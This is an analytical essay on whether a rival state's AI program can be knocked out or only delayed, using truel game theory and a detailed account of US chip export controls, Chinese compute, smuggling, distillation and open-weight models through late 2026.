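# Can a Rival AI Power Be Knocked Out, or Only Delayed?

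## What does a truel assume, and what could be hit in an AI program?

A truel is a duel among three players, each of whom may shoot at either of the others. Game theorists have studied it for decades because its results are strange. In many versions, the most accurate player is the least likely to survive, and the least accurate does best by missing on purpose. The economist Martin Shubik drew a parallel with world politics in 1954, arguing that a weak country can profit from a fight between two stronger ones, according to Ilinskiy, Izmalkov and Savvateev's *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* (2024). David Silverman, who set the puzzle in his 1971 book *Your Move*, asked whether it held a lesson for international relations (reprinted in Futility Closet, 2010).

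Modeling states that compete over artificial intelligence as players in a truel seems natural, but it assumes that a hit removes its target for good. Attacks on a real AI program, meaning everything a state and its companies use to build leading AI, may do much less than that. A rival can cut off the program's chips, lure away its researchers, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centers. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would have states deter each other's bids for dominance by threatening this kind of sabotage.

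### The rules

Shubik coined the name "truel", but the puzzle is older. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* credits it to Clark Kinnaird's *Encyclopedia of Puzzles and Pastimes* of 1946, though Ilinskiy and colleagues also list a puzzle book from 1937. The contestants customarily fire at each other's balloons, and a player whose balloon bursts is out. D. Marc Kilgour worked out much of the theory in the 1970s, and he and Steven Brams surveyed the variants in their 1997 article "The Truel".

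Marksmanship is the probability that a player hits the chosen target. In the standard setup, each of the three players has a fixed marksmanship that everyone knows and that is the same against either opponent. Players may fire in a fixed rotation, simultaneously, or one at a time with the shooter drawn at random before each shot. Ammunition may be limited or unlimited. Some versions allow players to miss deliberately, and others forbid it. Usually only a sole survivor wins anything, but in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000), each player wants first to survive, then to have as few surviving opponents as possible, and then, if one opponent survives, for it to be the one they dislike less.

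Changing one of these rules can change each player's chance of winning. Ferguson gives a case in which the players hit with probability 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. In a fixed rotation, averaging over which of the two stronger players starts, their chances of winning are about 33%, 19% and 48%. The weakest player gets that 48% by firing into the ground until one of the others has been hit. With a random draw before every shot, the chances become 30%, 33% and 37%, and the weakest player does better to shoot at the strongest. Missing on purpose in a rotation guarantees the weakest player the first shot in the final duel, but with a random draw either survivor may shoot first.

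### One case, worked through

Suppose A hits one time in three, B hits two times in three, and C never misses. They take turns firing in that order, with unlimited ammunition, until one player is left. Flitney and Abbott solve this case in *Quantum two and three person duels* before they move on to more exotic ones.

It is easiest to start from the end, with two players standing. Say the player whose turn it is hits with probability x and the opponent with probability y. The first shooter wins at once with probability x. If both miss, which happens with probability (1 − x)(1 − y), they are back where they started. So the first shooter's chance p satisfies

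p = x + (1 − x)(1 − y)p, which gives p = x / (x + y − xy).

A could end up in any of four duels:

- A shoots first against B and wins with probability (1/3) / (7/9) = 3/7.
- B shoots first against A and wins with probability 6/7, which leaves A with 1/7.
- A shoots first against C. A gets exactly one shot, so A's chance is 1/3.
- C shoots first against A, and A has no chance.

When all three are alive, C would rather shoot B than A, because A is the easier opponent to face afterwards. B can work this out, and C doesn't miss, so B has to fire at C before C's turn. If B shot A instead, B would be left alone with C, and C would shoot next.

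If A fires into the air, then, B fires at C. With probability 2/3 B hits, and A opens a duel against B. With probability 1/3 B misses, C shoots B, and A gets one shot at C. The survival chances are:

- A: (2/3)(3/7) + (1/3)(1/3) = 2/7 + 1/9 = 25/63
- B: (2/3)(4/7) = 24/63
- C: (1/3)(2/3) = 14/63

If A aims at C instead, a hit gives B the first shot in the duel that follows, and A's chance drops to 1/7. A miss leaves A with a 25/63 chance, the same as a shot into the air. A's overall chance is therefore (1/3)(1/7) + (2/3)(25/63) = 59/189. Aiming at B is worse still, because C shoots A next if A hits. A can win only after a miss, so the chance is (2/3)(25/63) = 50/189.

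The same steps give the other players' chances, here over a common denominator.

| A's first shot | A survives | B survives | C survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the air | 75/189 (40%) | 72/189 (38%) | 42/189 (22%) |
| At C | 59/189 (31%) | 102/189 (54%) | 28/189 (15%) |
| At B | 50/189 (26%) | 48/189 (25%) | 91/189 (48%) |

B is the one who gains when A shoots at C. A does the work of weakening the strongest player, and B collects.

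Firing into the air isn't always the weakest player's best opening, and *Game of the truel* (Xu, 2012) examines when it is. A should shoot at C only if a hit would leave A better off than a miss. In the case above it would not, since A's chance of winning is 1/7 after a hit and 25/63 after a miss. But if B hits only one time in four and A one time in five, A's chance is 3/8 after a hit and 11/40 after a miss, so A should shoot at C. A does better to hold back when B is good enough to eliminate C without help. *Truels and strategies for survival* (Dorraki, Allison and Abbott, 2019) reports simulations of a million truels for each pair of accuracies for A and B, against a C who never misses. A was the favorite across a far larger range of these pairs when A fired into the air than when A fired at C.

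Whether anybody shoots depends heavily on how the game ends. If all three players are perfect shots with endless bullets, Flitney and Abbott find that nobody shoots, because whoever kills first becomes the remaining player's target. Bossert and colleagues fix the number of rounds in advance, and in their truels somebody always shoots. When the players fire simultaneously over two or more rounds, nobody survives. The strongest player isn't always at a disadvantage. Ilinskiy and colleagues end the game with nothing for anyone if all three abstain in a row, and they construct an equilibrium in which the strongest player has the best odds and the two stronger players sometimes hold their fire to force the weakest to shoot.

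### What a hit does in the game

All these results assume that a hit is permanent, disarming and public. When B hits C in the worked case, A faces a duel with B alone, and the figure of 3/7 depends on C never coming back. In the rules that Ilinskiy and colleagues set out, eliminated players do not shoot. Everyone sees who aimed at whom and whether the shot hit, so the next player knows exactly which opponents remain.

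Theorists have relaxed the last of these assumptions in "silent" truels, where players can't see who the target was. Permanence is harder to give up because the duel formulas depend on it, and truels in which a hit only delays its target need different arithmetic. Flitney and Abbott do drop it in their quantum version, where a later shot can bring a dead player back to life, and they remark that such a player "has not been removed from the game". In the classical literature, Kilgour and Brams hoped that their findings would make aggressive players less keen on "quick but temporary wins", in a passage that *Truel in the Sun* (2020) quotes. But they meant a win after which the winner faces another shooter, and the loser in their game stays dead.

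In a truel, a hit disarms the target, and everyone sees it. An attack on a state's AI program could succeed completely without disarming the state or being visible to everyone. A state that lost all its data centers would still have its missiles, its hackers and its control over exports, and could use any of them against the attacker that same day. A company whose training run fails may need time to work out whether the cause was sabotage or a bug, and it may have reasons to keep quiet about either.

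### What there is to hit

An AI program is several different kinds of thing, and they break in different ways.

| Part | Physical? | Can someone copy it? | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes | No; factories have to make more | At home, and in data centers abroad |
| Chip supply chain | Yes, plus know-how | Only slowly | Across several countries |
| Data centers and power | Yes | No; crews have to rebuild | Mostly at home, some in partner states |
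| People | Yes | No, but they can teach others | Wherever they choose to work, within limits |
| Methods | No | Yes, through papers, code and memory | Anywhere |
| Model weights | No, though they need storage | Yes, exactly | Anywhere that holds a copy |
| Money | No | No, but new investors can replace it | Domestic and foreign markets |

The chip supply chain means the factories, machines, memory makers and packaging plants that AI chips depend on. Most of the leading chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which relies on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, so even the American program depends on plants that the United States doesn't govern. The Austrian institute oiip describes the whole range of inputs as full of chokepoints and near monopolies. An attacker can do a lot of damage by hitting a single chokepoint, but the attack may harm a neutral country or the attacker's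 own supplies.

Some computing capacity is also abroad. President Trump visited the Middle East in May 2025 to sign large AI chip deals with allies there, according to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025). Chips in such places may serve an American company from another country's territory. An attacker could hit them without striking US territory, and the host government could switch them off without using force.

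Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are much harder to destroy than factories because they are a file that can be copied. Destroying one copy achieves nothing if another exists in a different building, and with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, copies exist all over the world. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, on its index of model capability. This suggests a limit to how far any attack could set a program back. A program that somehow lost all its own weights could restart from a public model that was months behind the frontier, provided it still had the chips to run it. But a public model protects a program less than the short gap suggests, because training the next model also takes compute (the computing capacity available for training and running models)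 and people who know how.

Money is harder to classify as a target. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford University's AI Index, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. No weapon can destroy that money directly, though an attack that frightened investors might reduce it. The money and the laboratories also have many owners. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier developers in America and a changing group of dozens in China. If the best Chinese laboratory were disabled, many others would remain, and some might hire its staff. By that count, the American program has fewer firms to hit, although each is enormous.

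### Removal, delay and degradation

The truel has one kind of hit. For AI programs it helps to have three grades.

*Removal*, the standard in a truel, means that the target can never again compete for the lead or shoot back. A state that gives up on AI but keeps its missiles has not been removed, because it can still shoot back. *Delay* means that the target reaches a given capability later than it would have, and is measured in months. *Degradation* means that the target keeps progressing, but more slowly for as long as the pressure lasts. *Recovery* is whatever the target does to regain what it lost, by rebuilding, finding substitutes or moving resources from elsewhere.

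Suppose a program expects to reach some capability in twelve months. If an attack stops all work for three months and the program then resumes at its old speed, the result is a delay. The program reaches the capability in month fifteen and stays three months behind. If an embargo instead cuts the rate of progress to 80%, the result is degradation. The first twelve months of work also take fifteen, but if the embargo holds, so do the next twelve, and the program is then six months late. Degradation keeps adding to the delay until the pressure ends or the target finds a way around it, but the attacker has to keep spending resources to maintain the pressure.

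A delay can turn into a removal if the leader reaches lock-in, the point at which it can stop others from ever catching up. A rival's three-month delay may then become permanent. The timing of the delay matters more than its length in this case, and nobody knows when lock-in would come, or whether such a point exists.

### Who is playing in late 2026

Two states clearly belong in the game. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap in late November at up to nine months. Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index instead describes near parity, with a performance gap of only 2.7%. Both can be right, since the Stanford figure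 measures test scores rather than time, and a few points may take months to gain. The gap in months is the useful measure for questions about delay.

It is unclear who the third player would be. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) calls the contest a two-horse race for now and leaves open whether others will join. *Triadic Contest* (2026), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, names the European Union as a third power, but it is about the contest over how the world governs AI. On building the technology, oiip argues that no state except the United States and China can realistically secure every layer of it, however much it spends. A third player might still be able to harm a program without being in the race itself. No one expects the Netherlands to train the leading model, for example, but it could do serious harm to either program by withholding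 chipmaking machines.

Suppose a third player took a shot at the leader when the lead was seven months, Epoch AI's average. A three-month delay would leave American models about four months ahead. China would move in front only if the delay exceeded seven months, assuming Chinese laboratories kept their own pace, which they might not. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, among the pressures on them. To the extent that Chinese laboratories distill American models, delaying those models would slow Chinese progress too.

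## How far have chip export controls set China back?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's AI program by restricting what it can buy. Chinese laboratories keep working, but the restrictions leave them with less equipment than they want.

After four years of chip export controls, China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and its best chip is about four years behind the American equivalent. But its best models are less than a year behind.

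### What the controls cover

An export control is usually a license requirement rather than a flat ban. A company that wants to send a controlled item to China has to apply to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions.

For chips, BIS uses a score called total processing performance. It is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The score leaves out software and much else that matters in practice, but anyone can calculate it from a data sheet.

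BIS also restricts chipmaking machines to keep China from making the chips it can't import. The most important are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. China can't buy ASML's most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, therefore has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines. Epoch AI notes in a study of Huawei's prospects that this lowers output and raises costs.

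Export controls also target high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data. A fast processor with too little HBM sits idle much of the time. Nearly all of the world's supply comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron.

Most of the controlled goods are made outside the United States. The foreign direct product rule lets the US require a license for an item made abroad if American technology, software or equipment went into making it. TSMC's factories in Taiwan use American tools, so TSMC needs a US license to make an advanced AI chip for a restricted Chinese customer.

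### From October 2022 to December 2026

Controls on chipmaking equipment for China go back to 2019, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. The broad controls began on October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment together. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then made slower versions for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the test to cover those chips. The 2023 rules also blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, as McGuire notes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*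 (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.

Policy then went back and forth. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that would also have covered some model weights. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did tighten controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and official Nvidia exports to China paused. In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by such companies, but in November it suspended that extension for a year (BIS, 2025).

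The largest relaxation came in January 2026, when the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. The exporter must certify that American buyers have enough of the chip and that production for China won't take factory capacity away from them. The buyer in China must show adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The US government also takes a quarter of the proceeds, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026).

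The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales appear to have stayed far below three million. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, relaying Financial Times reporting, forecast that Huawei would hold 60% of the Chinese market by the end of 2026.

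The newest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies use without owning. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centers in third countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million in total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers already above that limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there, and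 formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

McGuire expected Congress to pass three more measures by the end of 2026. One of them, the MATCH Act, would ban the export to China of all ASML immersion lithography machines, the older type that Chinese factories still depend on.

### China's share of the world's compute

Analysts usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data. China's share is about 18% by number of chips but only 10% by computing power, because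 so many of the chips in China are weak.

Other estimates differ mainly in what they count.

| What the estimate counts | Estimate for China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled or rented ones, at the end of 2025 | Just over 5% of the world total | Epoch AI |
| Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including domestic ones | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Chips in China plus estimated use of Western clouds | About 2.7 million H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk |

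The figure for ownership comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which also finds that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* independently estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on the amount of computing that China's AI industry seems to need. Either figure is about 14% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold worldwide since 2022.

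By all of these estimates, China is far behind, and its compute is also more scattered. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Large training runs need many chips working closely together, so a national total overstates what any one Chinese laboratory can use.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

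Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC makes a growing share of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. On paper, Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 and less than a sixth as much as its B300. Huawei's expected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

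Memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI reconstructs where Huawei's memory for 2026 comes from:

- About 750,000 chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.
- About 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled from abroad or obtained through smugglers in 2025.
- About 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- About 80,000 use newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

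A third of the chips depend on foreign memory that the controls are supposed to keep out, and only about a sixth use Chinese memory. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 relied even more heavily on foreign parts. A teardown found TSMC processors and South Korean memory inside it. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

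Even if China smuggled in ten times its own supply of usable high-bandwidth memory during 2028, Huawei's output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its weaker processors would then limit it more than memory. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

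Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 chips at high speed, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Lower prices also narrow the gap. If a Huawei Ascend 950 costs about $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 about $40,000, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and the two may offer equal data-transfer speed per dollar. Lower prices do little for China, though, because it can't make enough chips.

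### The gap in months

Chinese models have done far better than Chinese chips. Epoch AI puts their average lag since 2023 at seven months, and more recent estimates are both shorter and longer. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimates four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed's figure for late November 2026 was up to nine months. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, more than two years after the controls began. It came out a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and performed about as well, according to CNAS.

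For a crude estimate from these figures, suppose that China was level with the United States in October 2022 and that the controls caused the entire seven-month gap. In the 50 months since, Chinese laboratories would have made the progress that American ones made in 43, or 86% of the American rate. But Chinese laboratories were already behind in 2022, so the controls probably explain only part of the gap. They could have set China back by more than seven months only if it would otherwise have moved ahead of the United States.

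Percentage gaps in test scores look smaller still. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China's shortfall averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year and fell to 6% in June 2026. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. The Chinese state owns China Daily, but Bloomberg's estimate also shows the gap narrowing. Like the Stanford index's 2.7%, these test-score gaps don't translate into months.

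### Why a compute gap need not become a model gap

The lag in model quality may not reflect the full effect of a compute shortage, because training a leading model takes only part of a country's compute. The rest goes to experiments and serving users, and a shortage may hurt these activities first. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits this explanation, though low prices would also hold down the Chinese firms' revenue.

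The effect of a control may appear years after BIS writes it, because a laboratory that loses access to new chips keeps the ones it has, and Huawei could spend 2025 and 2026 using up its stockpile. CNAS argued in 2025 that the gap between American and Chinese models should widen as the controls take hold, if technical trends continue. Ahmed's estimate of up to nine months is consistent with that, but other estimates from the same year suggest the opposite.

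In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, and researchers who return from abroad. If China were seven months behind a fast-moving leader and the leader stopped, China wouldn't necessarily reach the same point seven months later, because some of what it relies on would stop arriving.

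This affects how to interpret the truel, because a gap measured in months shows how closely China can follow but is weaker evidence of how fast it could advance if it were in the lead.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smuggling supplies a large part of China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI notes that its estimate is somewhat higher than those from CNAS and ChinaTalk, though the ranges overlap. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered the country.

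Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This is indirect evidence of smuggling, since trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, but the difference is large.

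At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expressed regret and admitted he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. He did not tell the senators how many chips had been diverted. McGuire, who favors stricter controls, calls his answers evasive and says that the quantity was the most important thing to establish.

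Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. McGuire describes its growth, drawing on New York Times reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States tightened its rules, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly created Singaporean entity. Four days later it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had almost no money and no experience of running data centers, but it secured the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. None of the sellers needed a license, because Megaspeed was formally Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

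The amount of smuggled compute is small compared with American supply. Epoch AI's median estimate for all years of smuggling combined is less than 3% of the compute it expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Smuggling has left Chinese laboratories better equipped than the controls were meant to allow, but it hasn't brought China's total compute close to America's.

Rented compute could matter more, and far less is known about it. For years, Chinese companies couldn't buy restricted chips but could generally rent them legally in foreign data centers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount Chinese companies could be using at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling rather than an estimate, and the range is so wide because cloud companies don't publish what they rent to whom.

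A cloud company can cut off access to rented chips the same day by ending the contract, but customs officers can't recover a smuggled server that is already running in Shenzhen. If companies comply with the November 2026 rule, it could therefore take away compute that Chinese laboratories already use, whereas the older controls mostly limited how much they could add.

### Making do with less

Scarcity has also pushed Chinese developers to use computing more efficiently. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts American laboratories, which use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, with Chinese firms that accept somewhat lower performance for much less computing. CNAS describes DeepSeek-R1 as a demonstration that a Chinese firm could do more with fewer chips. But DeepSeek published its methods, so an American company with ten times the compute can use them too. Efficiency reduces the harm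 the controls do to China in absolute terms, but it narrows the gap only to the extent that Americans fail to copy the methods or don't need to.

Chinese laboratories are also moving some of their work onto domestic chips. Official Nvidia exports dried up, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated performance. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and are starting to be used in training. Meituan, a food-delivery company, makes the most ambitious claim, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats as open questions whether that claim is plausible and how close China is to training frontier models entirely on its own hardware.

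### Distillation

Distillation gives a developer some of the benefit of a rival's compute without the chips. An American company spends heavily to train a strong model, the "teacher". A Chinese team sends the teacher questions, keeps the good answers and uses them to train a smaller "student". The team never sees the teacher's weights. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a team can reuse the answer to one expensive query as often as it likes.

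For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process in which OpenAI models generated material in various languages and a scoring step preceded the training of smaller models. By 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan was using GPT-4o to produce plans for coordinating several AI agents, so that a smaller model could learn to coordinate them.

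These examples are fairly open, and distillation is common outside China too. The US government objects to the scale and the lack of permission. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. Distillation as such is not illegal, and breaking a company's terms of service does not necessarily break the law.

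American officials had already raised the matter privately at talks in Chengdu in July, warning Chinese regulators that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development. A US official familiar with the exchange said they were open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but Reuters found no document in which it instructed companies to distill American models.

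Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each account suits the side it comes from, since Washington would like enforcement to be able to widen the gap again and the Chinese companies would like credit for their own work.

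The published examples show that distillation is widespread, but not how much it contributes to a model's strength, because they involve adding a few thousand answers to a model that is already strong. A crackdown would be a better test. If American companies block distillation and the gap then grows, that would support Washington's view. But the result would be hard to interpret in late 2026, because the new limits on rented chips took effect at about the same time.

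Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to the Reuters report. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying heavily on it could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A model trained mostly on another model's outputs can stay close behind it, but has no obvious way to surpass it by the same method.

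### Open weights

Chinese companies have also published the weights of many of their best models, which helps them catch up. Researchers elsewhere in China can start from a strong model instead of training one from scratch, as the Shanghai team did with Alibaba's Qwen. Foreign users can run the models on their own hardware, so the developer gains users without needing the chips to serve them. Good free models also make it harder for American companies to turn their lead into revenue.

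Other countries also benefit from China's open models, however. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on them. Publishing weights brings a country closer to the leader by raising the level that everyone can reach, including its rivals.

Distillation and open weights both reduce what an attacker can achieve with export controls, because neither leaves anything to confiscate. Once a Chinese model has been trained on an American model's outputs and its weights have been copied to thousands of computers, a ban on access to the American model only prevents further distillation.

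### Have the controls made China self-sufficient sooner?

Critics argue that the controls defeat their own purpose. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to use Huawei's weaker hardware and less mature software. If it can't buy them, Huawei gets a large protected market, which brings in revenue to improve its products and customers who find their faults. CNAS, which supports export controls, accepts that relying on them too heavily could encourage rival supply chains, and points to the nearly $100 billion that China is investing through its state chip fund.

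A common argument is that China would have built up its own chip industry even without the controls. Hugging Face notes that domestic chip production was under way years before the AI boom. China's state chip fund dates from 2014, five years before the first equipment controls that CNAS lists and eight years before the October 2022 rules. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), given to Congress, describes a Chinese policy that covers everything from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications. Beijing has also turned down American chips it could have had. In September 2025, the Chinese internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for China, according to the Financial Times.

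The dates support the reply about the government's intentions. They support it less well for Chinese companies, which bought Nvidia's chips for as long as they legally could and, judging by the smuggling, kept buying them afterward. The controls did change what these companies chose, and Huawei's market share has risen as a result.

The critics' argument is strongest against controls on finished chips taken alone. A ban on chips increases demand for Chinese substitutes, while a ban on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory limits how many substitutes China can make. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the second effect is larger for now. Huawei has more willing customers than it can supply, and extra demand can't produce memory that Chinese factories don't yet know how to make in volume. That demand does give the factories a financial incentive to learn. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have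 73 times Huawei's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 and 11 times in 2028.

So the controls may well end China's need for American chips sooner, while leaving it with much less compute until then. The shortage matters more if the race ends by the early 2030s, but the critics could be right if it lasts longer.

### Controls that wear out

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, gives a general reason to expect only a delay. In its framework, actors acquire an AI capability if its value to them exceeds its cost. Once someone has shown that the capability is possible, the cost falls as hardware improves, methods get more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors find it worth having. The authorities then have to hold back a growing number of actors, even if their policy on who may have the capability stays the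 same. Eventually, enforcement may take more work than they can sustain.

An export control raises the cost of an AI capability, which delays China until falling costs cancel the increase. If a control makes a capability four times as expensive, the delay is two years if the cost halves every year, or about seven months if it falls tenfold every year. In general, the delay is log(m) / log(f) years, where m is the multiple by which the control raises the cost and f is the factor by which the cost falls each year.

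Sytsma concludes that controls can buy time but may not achieve permanent containment. Containment fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. One way to buy more time is to choose enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Sytsma would use that time to build defenses and to control the other things someone needs to turn an AI capability into harm.

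The framework fits a rival superpower less well than it fits the many smaller actors it mainly concerns. Raising the price changes the decision of an actor who was unsure whether the capability was worth having. China's government is sure, and would pay several times the price. A control can still limit the quantity China gets, since China can't buy an extreme ultraviolet machine at any price if ASML isn't allowed to sell it one. And because the leader keeps advancing, a control that delays each new capability by seven months will keep China seven months behind for as long as the control holds, even though China will eventually get all of them. In a truel with a lock-in point, that lag might be enough to decide the outcome.

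### China's counter-shot

China has export controls of its own. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in hard drives, motors, weapons and chipmaking machines. It also produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium, which some specialized chips contain.

Beijing began using this position soon after the first American chip rules. In July 2023 it announced license requirements for gallium and germanium. On December 3, 2024, a day after BIS announced its rule on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during a fight over tariffs, it added license requirements for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks Ford had to idle a car plant in Chicago for lack of magnets.

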